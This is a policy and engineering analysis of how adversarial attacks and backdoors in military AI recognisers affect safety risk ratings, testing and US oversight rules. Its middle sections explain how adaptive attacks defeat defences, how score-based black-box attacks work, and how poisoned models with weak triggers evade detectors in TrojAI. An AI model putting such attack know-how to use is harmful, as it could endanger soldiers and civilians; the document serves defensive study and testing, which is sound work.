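The effect on a risk rating is easiest to see in an example. The system described here and all its numbers are invented. A recogniser at an air base labels approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile, and an operator checks each hostile label before a missile launches. Over the system's life, the recogniser meets 1,000 friendly aircraft. It mistakes 1 in 100,000 for hostile, and the operator misses 5% of those mistakes. The expected number of accidental shootdowns is:

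1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0005

On the department's example scale, a probability of at least one in a million but less than one in a thousand is Remote. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is Catastrophic, so the risk matrix rates a Remote chance of it as Serious.

Now suppose that an enemy might attempt one attack during the system's life, perhaps by broadcasting a signal that makes a friendly aircraft look hostile to the recogniser. Call the probability of that attempt q. The attack fools the recogniser 60% of the time, and the operator again misses 5% of the mistakes. The attack therefore adds:

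q × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03q

The total is 0.0005 + 0.03q. If q exceeds about 1.7%, the total passes 0.001, where the Occasional level begins, and the rating becomes High.

| Probability of one attempt (q) | Total probability of a shootdown | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | Remote | Serious |
| 1% | 0.0008 | Remote | Serious |
| 2% | 0.0011 | Occasional | High |
| 10% | 0.0035 | Occasional | High |
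| 100% | 0.0305 | Probable | High |

A program executive officer may accept a Serious risk, but a High risk has to go to a more senior official. Which official decides here depends on whether q is 1% or 2%, and nobody has measured q. A better recogniser would not solve the problem, because even if it never mistook a friendly aircraft for hostile by accident, the risk would be High for any q above about 3.3%.

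An enemy may also try more than once. If the enemy is certain to attack and makes twenty independent attempts, the probability that at least one causes a shootdown is:

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.46

That probability falls in the highest level, Frequent, which starts at 0.1. Four attempts would reach it. If q is instead the probability that the enemy mounts a campaign of twenty attempts, the rating becomes High once q exceeds about 0.11%.

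### How much the assumptions matter

Even the accidental error rate, which looks like the most reliable number in the example, would be hard to establish. Testers would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a mistake to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the recogniser misidentifies fewer than 1 in 100,000 friendly aircraft. A real program would probably have to simulate most of these encounters.

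The assumption that the operator misses only 5% of mistakes is probably too optimistic for an attack. An enemy would choose a busy moment, and might feed the same false signal to the display the operator uses to check the label. If the operator missed half of the mistakes caused by an attack, the added risk would be 0.3q, and the rating would become High when q reached about 0.17%.

The 60% success rate may be too high or too low. Published attacks succeed between 0% and 100% of the time, and most of those on vehicles aim to hide something rather than make a friend look hostile. If the success rate were 5%, q would have to exceed 20% to change the rating.

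The twenty attempts may also not be independent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the enemy's signal always fools this model and a 40% chance that it never does. Twenty attempts then give a probability of about 38% instead of 46%, because repeating a signal that doesn't work achieves nothing. The base might change its procedures after catching the first false label, and the enemy might improve the signal after each failure.

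q still matters under each of these changes. They move the threshold between roughly 0.1% and 20%, and a reasonable person could defend any value of q in that range.

### Rating the risk without measuring q

The simplest solution is to assume that the attack happens and set q to 1. Engineers already do something similar when they test munitions by shooting bullets at them, without asking how likely an enemy is to hit them. At the invented base, this gives a probability of 0.0305 and a High risk. The designers could bring the rating back to Serious by reducing the attack's success rate to below 1%, or by improving the checking until fewer than about 1 in 610 mistakes got past it, and testers could measure either change.

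But this method would probably rate almost every weapon with a recogniser as High, so the officials who accept High risks would struggle to tell which weapons most needed their attention. The program also has to decide how many attacks to assume. If it assumes twenty attacks instead of one, the success rate would have to fall below about 1 in 2,000.

Another option is to ask intelligence agencies to estimate q, since they may know whether the enemy has captured one of the recognisers or has practised deceiving a similar one. But the lowest band on the US intelligence agencies' standard likelihood scale runs from 1% to 5%. The 1.7% threshold lies inside that band, so even the lowest estimate could not settle the rating. The intelligence and safety scales also define "remote" differently, as 1% to 5% and less than 0.1% respectively. An estimate could also be out of date long before a weapon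 with a thirty-year service life is retired.

Engineers could instead rate how much effort an attack requires. Evaluators of commercial security products already do this, scoring an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A test team can observe most of these directly, but the ratings may become outdated. DARPA's *GARD*, a program page from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of the target and are increasingly strong against countermeasures.

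The effort an attack takes is also a poor substitute for its probability. Attackers may ignore an easy attack that achieves little, while a state might spend years on a difficult one that could make an air base shoot down its own aircraft. The department lets a program use a different probability scale or matrix with formal approval, but any alternative must derive from the standard tables. A program that wanted to replace likelihood with effort would have to explain how its effort scale derives from the standard likelihood scale.

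The level-of-rigor approach does not use probability. The invented recogniser needs a person to complete the engagement, which resembles software control category 3, but that category also requires several independent safeguards, and the base has only the operator. Category 2 therefore seems the better fit. With a Catastrophic severity, that gives a software criticality index of 1, which requires the most demanding set of tasks. The result is the same whether q is zero or one.

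The weakness is in the tasks themselves, because the department's optional guidance doesn't mention attacks. It suggests tests of safety functions, interfaces, failure modes and out-of-bounds values, along with repeat tests after changes and tests by independent teams. Out-of-bounds testing normally means feeding software values outside the range it should accept, such as a negative altitude. It may not catch an adversarial image, because every pixel can have a value within the accepted range.

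The guidance also advises programs to treat insufficient evidence as risk, and a safety engineer could cite this to argue for attack tests. If nobody has tried to fool the recogniser, the evidence about its mistakes is arguably insufficient.

The most defensible approach is probably to use level of rigor to justify attack testing, then to assume an attack when calculating the risk. The official could see the rating with and without the attack, and any estimate of q would be shown separately as someone's judgement instead of being combined into a total. This approach depends on testers finding a believable replacement for the invented 60%.

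### Attacks designed around the defence

Testing can show how often an attack works when somebody tries it, but not whether an enemy will attack. To show with 95% confidence that a particular attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a success. The result would apply only to that attack, and a more sophisticated one might still succeed.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), variants of known, simple attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences. The paper warns that building a strong defence can look "deceptively easy" when researchers test it only against fixed attacks or attackers with little computing power. A convincing test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The paper is mainly about safeguards for language models, but its warning about fixed attacks comes from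 a decade of work on adversarial examples, such as altered images.

Many defences fail because they make a model's mistakes harder to find without removing them. A defence might randomly resize every image, so that the attacker's calculation of how to change the pixels gives a different answer each time. An ordinary attack then fails, and the defence looks strong. An adaptive attacker repeats the calculation over many random sizes and averages the answers to recover a useful direction for changing the pixels. Designers of adversarial patches average over camera views for much the same reason.

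Recent work on black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no copy of the model, shows the same contest between attackers and defenders. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits an input, reads the model's confidence score, makes a small change and keeps it if the score moves the right way. Some defences adjust the reported scores to mislead this search. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can bypass even state-of-the-art defences of this type. It also describes adaptive black-box attacks as largely unexplored, so there may be weaknesses that have not yet been found.

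*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Its defence adds a consistent bias to the information the attacker uses. Averaging does not remove this bias, as it can the random noise that some earlier defences added. The defence held up against two adaptive attacks and did better than two earlier defences, even when the researchers counted only the more successful attack. They acknowledge that this does not prove the bias was the cause. Two attacks are also a small sample of what an enemy might try, and an enemy who learned about the bias might find a way to correct for it.

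An enemy outside the invented base could not easily carry out a score-based attack, because it would not see the recogniser's scores. But an enemy with a captured copy of the recogniser could run as many queries as it liked. A reported success rate is therefore incomplete unless testers also state what the attacker knew and had access to.

SERC, a Pentagon-sponsored systems engineering research centre, recommended a similar change after a workshop it held with an Army weapons centre in September 2025. It recommended moving testing from fixed performance measures to "optimization-based falsification", in which a computer searches for conditions that disprove a safety claim, which is essentially what an attacker does. The idea is sound, but the recommendation appears in a list of key points that the organisers produced partly with Google's Gemini, so it is weak evidence of what the participants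 agreed.

### DARPA's GARD and SABER programs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded two programs directly relevant to the missing success rate. It created the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), because existing defences protected only against attacks their designers had specified in advance (DARPA, 2019). DARPA called the problem an "acute safety challenge", although it was describing deliberate deception.

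GARD researchers built a testbed called Armory, which lets researchers try defences against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test (DARPA, 2021). It uses a software library that covers evasion, poisoning and two kinds of attack that extract information from a model. Repeatable tests let a program compare two recognisers fairly, or check whether retraining has made one worse. But an adaptive enemy would avoid known attacks, so a good score in Armory cannot put an upper limit on the enemy's success.

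DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. DARPA's Turek said the program had built state-of-the-art defences and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. "State of the art" is a comparison with other defences, so an engineer can't tell from it whether GARD's defences would cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 50% or to 1%.

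The second program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is about red teams, groups that act as the enemy to find weaknesses. The program's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, says that researchers have usually tested attacks under much more controlled conditions than on a battlefield, and that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that in most demonstrations, researchers had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

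Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that there was no way to really quantify the real-world risks. He also thought testers had focused too much on the model. An enemy might manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that supplies the training data. At the invented base, the 60% would therefore have to cover several different ways of producing the same wrong label.

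Bastian described a four-stage program lasting about two years. The first four months are for planning. During the next nine months, the red team attacks self-driving ground vehicles in four exercises, and the organisers establish baseline measurements for attackers and defenders. The team then repeats the work with drones, and the last stage is for writing up the methods and lessons.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes two features of the exercises that make them more useful for rating risk. First, the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target, to show how much access matters. A program could then have separate success rates for enemies with and without a captured vehicle. Second, the team must consider effects on several sensors. A printed pattern that fools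 one sensor may not be enough, because the ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras.

SABER is at an early stage. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and in May Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. No results seem to be public yet. They will cover a few vehicles facing one skilled team. That would be much better evidence than a laboratory test, but it would not measure what a hostile state could do with more time.

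### Detecting backdoors

A red team may not find a backdoor, because it would have to guess the trigger. TrojAI, the backdoor research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), tested whether someone could detect a backdoor by inspecting the finished model. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on clean and poisoned models that the teams had not seen.

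Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the program.

The evaluators measured how reliably a detector ranked a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, with 1.0 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. In a round with language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0, but every backdoor in that test worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answer questions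 about a text, however, the median score fell by less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weak ones.

An enemy might be satisfied with a weak backdoor if the trigger will appear in the model's input many times. Suppose the backdoor works only 10% of the time at the invented base, where the operator still misses 5% of mistakes. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of causing a shootdown, but the chance of at least one shootdown in twenty attempts is about 9.5%, almost a hundred times the threshold for a High rating.

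Backdoors with realistic triggers may often be weak. Reese and colleagues describe a competition model with 16 backdoors. Small added pictures, such as a green star, triggered the wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time, while ordinary objects in the scene, such as a fork or a chair, did so only 18% to 43% of the time. A battlefield trigger would probably be more like an ordinary object. However, the triggers could sometimes be identified. Competing teams reconstructed images of them, and 100 people surveyed for the competition tried to pick each trigger from a list of eight options. With one team's images, 85% recognised the fork, but only 3% recognised an apple.

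Detectors also had trouble with clean models, which sometimes had "natural trojans", weaknesses learned from misleading patterns in ordinary data, such as cows that always appear on grass. Detectors often mistook these for deliberate backdoors. Such detections still matter to a safety engineer, because an enemy could exploit a natural trojan and a friendly unit could trigger it by accident. But they make a detector's alarm poor evidence that anybody attacked the model.

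Detectors also tended to fit the models they were trained on. Many were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, so a contractor using different settings could get less reliable results. Removing a backdoor after finding it remains an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be certain they have removed all of it.

Interpreting a detector's result also requires an estimate of how common backdoors are, which raises the same difficulty as estimating q. Suppose a hypothetical detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones. If 1 model in 10 is poisoned, a flagged model has a 67% chance of being poisoned. If only 1 in 1,000 is poisoned, the chance is less than 2%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the true one for military suppliers.

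### What a mathematical certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, however clever the attacker. It does not depend on q, and it covers attacks within that limit that nobody has tried. Vidot and colleagues treat this kind of robustness as part of showing that an aircraft system does its job when it receives abnormal inputs, including noise and faulty sensor readings. A safety engineer could therefore ask for a certificate without mentioning an enemy.

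One well-known certificate comes from randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. It then runs the model on every copy and gives the most common answer. If that answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

As before, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. To find the size of a change, square the change in each pixel value, add the squares and take the square root. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the calculation is:

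R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

Within R, the proof for randomised smoothing holds however the attacker searches. *Dashed Line Defense* groups the method with others that often fail under adaptive attacks, which may be true of its performance beyond R. Engineers estimate pA and pB from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The certificate covers only whether the answer will stay the same, so if the recogniser already labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, it shows that small changes won't correct the error.

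A patch is far too large for this certificate. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. If the patch changes each value by 0.3, its size is:

0.3 × √7,500 ≈ 26

That is about 40 times R. An attacker who stayed within R could change only four of the patch's 7,500 values by 0.3. For R to cover the whole patch with the same vote shares, σ would have to be about 20, and noise that strong would completely hide the image, since its values run only from 0 to 1.

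Researchers have developed other certificates specifically for patches, but these usually assume a maximum patch area, so they would not cover a larger panel either. For the invented base, engineers would also have to work out what a certified change means for a radio signal, such as how powerful and how close the enemy's transmitter would have to be.

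## Which US rules assign responsibility for attacks on models?

Testing a recogniser against attacks takes time and money, and a program is unlikely to do much of it unless an official has a duty to order the tests and act on the results. Several US rules create such duties. The most useful for weapons is a 2023 Department of Defense directive on autonomy, which lists enemy deception and coding errors together as causes of failure. Most of the other rules cover only deliberate attacks and treat them as a matter for cybersecurity staff.

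### The directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The troop carrier's turret seems autonomous, because it aims at whatever its recogniser picks out and fires unless the crew cancels the shot. The invented air base's missiles are probably semi-autonomous, because an operator checks each hostile label before a missile launches.

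The department wants to reduce failures that could lead to an unintended engagement, which it defines as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" as targets. For these weapons, that definition settles whose intent counts, which the definition of a mishap leaves open. If an enemy manipulates the turret into firing on friendly soldiers, the engagement is unintended because the crew and its commander did not intend it, even if the enemy did.

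The definition of failure is just as broad. A weapon fails if it loses some of its intended function or cannot "perform as intended or designed". The department's examples of causes include human error, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations. The same sentence also lists enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "other enemy countermeasures or actions". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the department repeated this list from the 2012 version of the directive. The definition has therefore covered both accidents and attacks since before nearly all the research on fooling recognisers with printed patterns.

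The list does not name patterned panels, but they are clearly enemy countermeasures. Poisoned training data would count as infiltration of the supply chain if the enemy worked through a supplier. The definition also covers the case where a contractor argues that a recogniser has no defect because it meets its specification. A gun that shoots its own side is not performing as intended, even if every part works as built.

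The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a recogniser on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, even if a commander orders a strike because of the recogniser's wrong label.

### Safety and security in one requirement

The directive covers safety and cybersecurity in a single requirement. Designers must give hardware and software appropriate "system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms, and cybersecurity", following MIL-STD-882E and DoDI 8500.01, the department's main cybersecurity instruction. How much protection is appropriate for a weapon such as the turret depends on what could happen if it attacked the wrong target or if "unauthorized parties" interfered with it.

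The department again partly separates safety from security when it assigns duties to the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command, and the directors of defence agencies. One item on their list covers anti-tamper mechanisms and system safety under MIL-STD-882E. The next covers cybersecurity and the ability to survive a cyber-attack. A later item combines these subjects and adds DoDI 5000.83, the instruction on program protection.

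Another item is the closest these rules come to describing the patterned panel. If a weapon uses AI, the same officials must design it to be resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing", which covers both fog and enemy deception. But the officials are several levels above the program manager, and the department does not specify which specialists should do the work for them.

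It also does not name anyone who must accept the risk that remains. The department explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, because a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. Someone has to decide what is acceptable, and MIL-STD-882E, which the directive cites, has a procedure for that decision.

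The definitions in the directive apply only to the directive, so a safety engineer cannot use them to change the meaning of "mishap" in MIL-STD-882E. But under the standard, programs must identify the requirements that apply to them, which is how the safety process for munitions came to cover bullets and fragments. Making AI resilient against attacks and spoofing is also a written requirement. This is probably the best argument for listing the panel in the turret's hazard tracking system, and it does not depend on whose intentions count in a mishap.

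### Who has to test for deception

The directive requires testing to provide enough confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A fixed set of altered images would not count as an adaptive adversary. The word "practicable" gives a program some room to exclude far-fetched attacks, so it might reasonably decline to test against a panel the size of a football pitch.

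Three offices share the oversight of testing:

- The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees standards for developmental testing and safety certification, with particular attention to unintended engagements and interference by unauthorised parties.
- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses whether weapons under that office's oversight have met the standards in realistic conditions, including "potential adversary action".
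- The Chief Digital and AI Officer issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, monitors their AI and cybersecurity, and advises the Secretary of Defense.

The under secretary also oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements", but only for the parts of a weapon that are not AI. The under secretary and the AI officer work together on requirements for the AI, which implement the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy. One of those principles requires AI to be reliable, with its "safety, security, and effectiveness" subject to testing throughout its life. This principle again covers accidents and attacks together, but an engineer could not work out from it how often an attack may succeed before the turret is unfit for service.

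Under a more promising duty in the same part of the directive, the under secretary's research priorities should include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. If the department set such a threshold for attacks, testers would know what rate of successful attacks they had to rule out. It is unclear whether the department has done so.

Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. If troops discovered a pattern that fooled the turret, the contractor could then retrain the recogniser. Testing after later software changes must confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A program could satisfy this by checking the interlock and the firing circuit, but it should also repeat its attack tests after any retraining.

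The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation's manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, dates from December 2024. Operational testers have troops use a weapon in combat-like conditions, often with other people playing the enemy. They can therefore discover that a panel fools the turret without first deciding whether the problem is a hazard or a vulnerability. They then assess how well the weapon works, but an official who reads their assessment does not, by reading it, accept the risk that someone will be killed.

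### Senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

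At the second review, the officials must verify that the weapon has safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures and that testing took account of possible enemy actions. They must also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to a failure. The same officials therefore see the evidence on both accidents and attacks, and can refuse to field the weapon because of either.

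The turret and the air base might not get this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, which probably covers the base as it stands. The base could still be exempt if its owners redesigned it to launch unless the operator intervened, because the department also exempts weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend a crewed vehicle, so the turret might qualify if it only protected the troop carrier. A turret sent out to hunt enemy vehicles would need the review, unless the Deputy Secretary waived it for urgent military need.

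These exemptions make sense because an operator facing a salvo of missiles has no time to select each target. But the operator also has little time to notice a false label, so the exempt weapons may be among the easiest to exploit. The duties on design and testing still apply to them, but they are exempt from the review in which three senior officials check that those duties have been carried out.

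A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Retraining the turret's recogniser might change the algorithms enough to require one. If an enemy invents a new pattern, however, the turret has not been modified, so a new review would not obviously be required. The military departments would have to catch the new pattern through their separate duty to watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing.

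The working group that supports the reviewers includes people from the policy, acquisition, engineering, legal, testing and AI offices and from four parts of the Joint Staff. Neither system safety nor program protection has a separate seat. The engineering representative could speak for both, since the under secretary's office has responsibilities in both.

### The order to rewrite the directive

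This arrangement may not last, because in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. He signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, and the 2023 text is the safest guide until a new one appears.

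The president asked for an update that fits the memorandum's general policy and ensures "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. That policy includes making AI reliable, robust and controllable, so the drafters have no obvious reason to drop the duty to resist adversarial attacks, although they have not been told to keep it.

The White House memorandum defined "AI incident response" to include recovery from "intentional or unintentional" loss of performance, and gave technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks as examples. If officials had to use that definition, the turret's owners would respond to a fooled recogniser in the same way whatever the cause. But none of the memorandum's public orders uses the term. The classified annex that the president ordered might use it, or the definition may be left over from an earlier draft.

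The orders do use the narrower term "AI security", which means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems across all their layers, including "data pipelines and labeling systems". This definition clearly covers poisoned training data, but it covers a panel in a field only if "integrity" includes giving correct answers about a scene that an enemy has arranged.

By early October 2026, the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency were to develop a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices. The secretary, acting through the National Security Agency, and the intelligence director also had to submit standard methods for testing AI by then. White House officials review both documents before publication, so the public may not see them for some time. The testing order gives a security agency a leading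 part in deciding how to test AI for military use. That agency may well insist on attack tests, but it has less reason to consider the risk that a weapon will hit friendly soldiers.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend. Taken literally, this covers every attack on a model. No agency could guarantee that for a system that relies on a camera, because anyone can stand in front of the camera. The requirement is probably aimed at suppliers that might switch off or restrict a product, since the suggested means are "contractual clauses or other means".

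### Program protection and authority to operate

DoDI 5000.83 makes the lead systems engineer responsible for protecting a program against deliberate attack. That duty covers poisoned data as a form of compromised software, but most readers would think a plan complete even if it left out panels and false radio signals.

The directive on autonomy makes this omission harder to defend. Senior officials must verify, before approving a weapon for fielding, that the program has implemented its safety and security measures in accordance with DoDI 5000.83. An official who knows that the weapon must resist adversarial attacks and spoofing could send back a protection plan that ignores them. If the weapon is exempt from this review, the official who approves the protection plan would have to notice that it ignores these threats.

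DoDI 8510.01, the instruction on the Risk Management Framework, comes closer to the safety process because an authorizing official signs for the remaining risk. But the official accepts the cybersecurity risk of the whole system based on its controls, and does not have to consider each way the system might kill someone.

The framework's announced successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, might not help against a panel that fools a recogniser. Its automated monitoring could detect the error only with an independent source of the correct identification, such as a second sensor or a crew member's report. The announcement does not settle who would provide that source.

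The department still handled operating authority and weapons safety separately in autumn 2026, at least for counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of these systems. The AI officer and the chief information officer were to create a single process for operating authority within 30 days. A counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, was to coordinate weapons safety reviews.

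Under the same memorandum, a military service may not repeat a safety review of a system for the same use unless a "material change creates new risk" [the outlet's wording]. An enemy's new method of making a friendly drone look hostile creates new risk, but it is debatable whether that counts as a material change if the system itself is the same. Hegseth also wanted a responsible owner for each approval hurdle, which gives a program someone to contact about a late signature but is different from having an owner for each risk.

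### The AI tailoring guide

The department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide is meant to help programs adapt the Risk Management Framework to AI. It does not require approval from any additional official. The authorizing official, whose role covers cybersecurity, still decides whether a program's chosen controls are enough.

An instruction on software development gave the guide some force. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies signed it on 31 August 2026 and that it took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the military may use AI tools to develop proprietary software only if the tools follow the guide's requirements and have formal cybersecurity approval. The instruction is about AI that writes code, so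 it would cover a coding assistant used on the turret's software but not the turret's recogniser.

Its method would suit a recogniser well, though. Developers must review AI-generated code for security vulnerabilities and "safety implications" before adding it to a product, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to any safety-critical or security-critical function. They also keep a record of the models, versions and significant data sets they used to generate or test the software. An investigator who suspected poisoning would want the same kind of record for the images used to train the recogniser.

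### Section 1512

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a policy for the "cybersecurity and associated governance" of AI and machine learning across the department. The policy must cover models used in national defence, which would include the turret's recogniser. The secretary had 180 days, until 16 June 2026.

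The statute lists seven threats that the policy must address:

- model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model
- model tampering
- data leakage
- adversarial prompt injection
- model extraction, which means copying a model, for instance by querying it many times
- model jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions
- supply chain attacks

The list does not mention printed patches, false sensor signals or data poisoning. It begins with "including", so the department may add to it, and poisoned data could count as a supply chain attack. Congress also asked for standards that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". "Corruption" fairly describes poisoning, but painting a pattern on a truck manipulates the truck directly and the system that detects it only indirectly.

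Several of the threats suggest that the drafters had chatbots in mind more than weapons. A policy that covered only the seven would protect a language model that summarises intelligence reports much better than a gun with a camera. It would also cover only attacks. Section 1512 does not mention accidents, deaths or system safety, so a department could comply fully without anyone comparing the new policy with the hazard tracking system.

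The policy must also include training to help staff identify and reduce weaknesses specific to AI, which could address the concern that cybersecurity teams often lack the expertise to recognise an attack on a model. It must cover security throughout a system's life, so it should still apply when a fielded recogniser is retrained.

The secretary also had to review the department's practices and report to the armed services committees of both houses by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in security against AI-specific threats, assess the risk from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern, and recommend improvements. The review could list physical attacks on recognisers as a gap, but the reviewers are not required to look for them.

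It is unclear whether the policy or the report has appeared. The report goes to two committees and Congress did not order its publication, so it could have been delivered on time without becoming public. The software instruction of September 2026 weakly suggests that the policy had not been issued by then. According to MeriTalk, the instruction relies on the tailoring guide for AI security requirements, whereas it might have cited a new policy if one existed. But MeriTalk's news summary could easily have left out such a citation.

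### The proposal for reporting incidents

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed requiring the Department of Defense to create a central program to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This would have made the choice between safety and security less important, at least for reporting. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the draft, which was part of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027.

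A covered incident would include an event in which an AI system operates outside its approved limits, suffers a material loss of performance, or causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm. A covered vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect the mission, compromise integrity, create safety risks or lead to unauthorised behaviour.

The panel that testers found before any enemy used it would therefore be reportable, because it is an exploitable weakness that creates a safety risk. Nobody would have to prove hostile intent or decide whether a death would count as a mishap. If the turret later fired on friendly troops, the same program would receive the report whether a panel or the evening sun had caused it to fire. A pattern that hid enemy armour would also be reportable, because it would affect the mission.

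The Secretary of Defense would choose an official to manage the program. Service members, civilian employees and contractors at any level could make protected disclosures. A contractor's engineer might still hesitate, because the draft promised only that a person reporting in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", which does not rule out action on other grounds.

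Wiley Rein's lawyers considered the definitions incredibly broad and noted that the draft did not define the "harms" it covered or make clear who had to report. They warned that contractors might become less willing to share unfinished models with the government. An office that received reports of every material loss of performance might also take months to reach the one about the panel. The program as described would deal with reports after someone had found a problem. It would not require anyone to look for attacks, or to accept the risk of one before soldiers stood in front of the gun.

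The armed services committee planned to consider the bill on 4 June, and it is unclear whether the proposal survived. The bill was not final in October, when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* discussed a Senate provision that might not reach the final text. It still seemed unfinished in early December, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

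### The Super Intelligence Office

On 18 November 2026 the department renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. The announcement, reprinted in Soldier Systems' *Archive for the 'AI / ML' Category* (2026), also describes a new logo and web address. Existing programs, contract solicitations and partnerships continue, and the announcement mentions no transfer of duties. The office therefore presumably keeps the jobs that the directive on autonomy gives to the AI officer, including providing guidance on testing and advising the secretary.

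An earlier change may matter more. On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). The under secretary also approves protection plans for the biggest programs, and the under secretary's staff publish the department's guidance on system safety engineering. If the safety, security and AI specialists disagreed about who should deal with the panel, the under secretary could now decide. However, Feinberg said the move was meant to speed up AI adoption, and he gave no instruction on this question.

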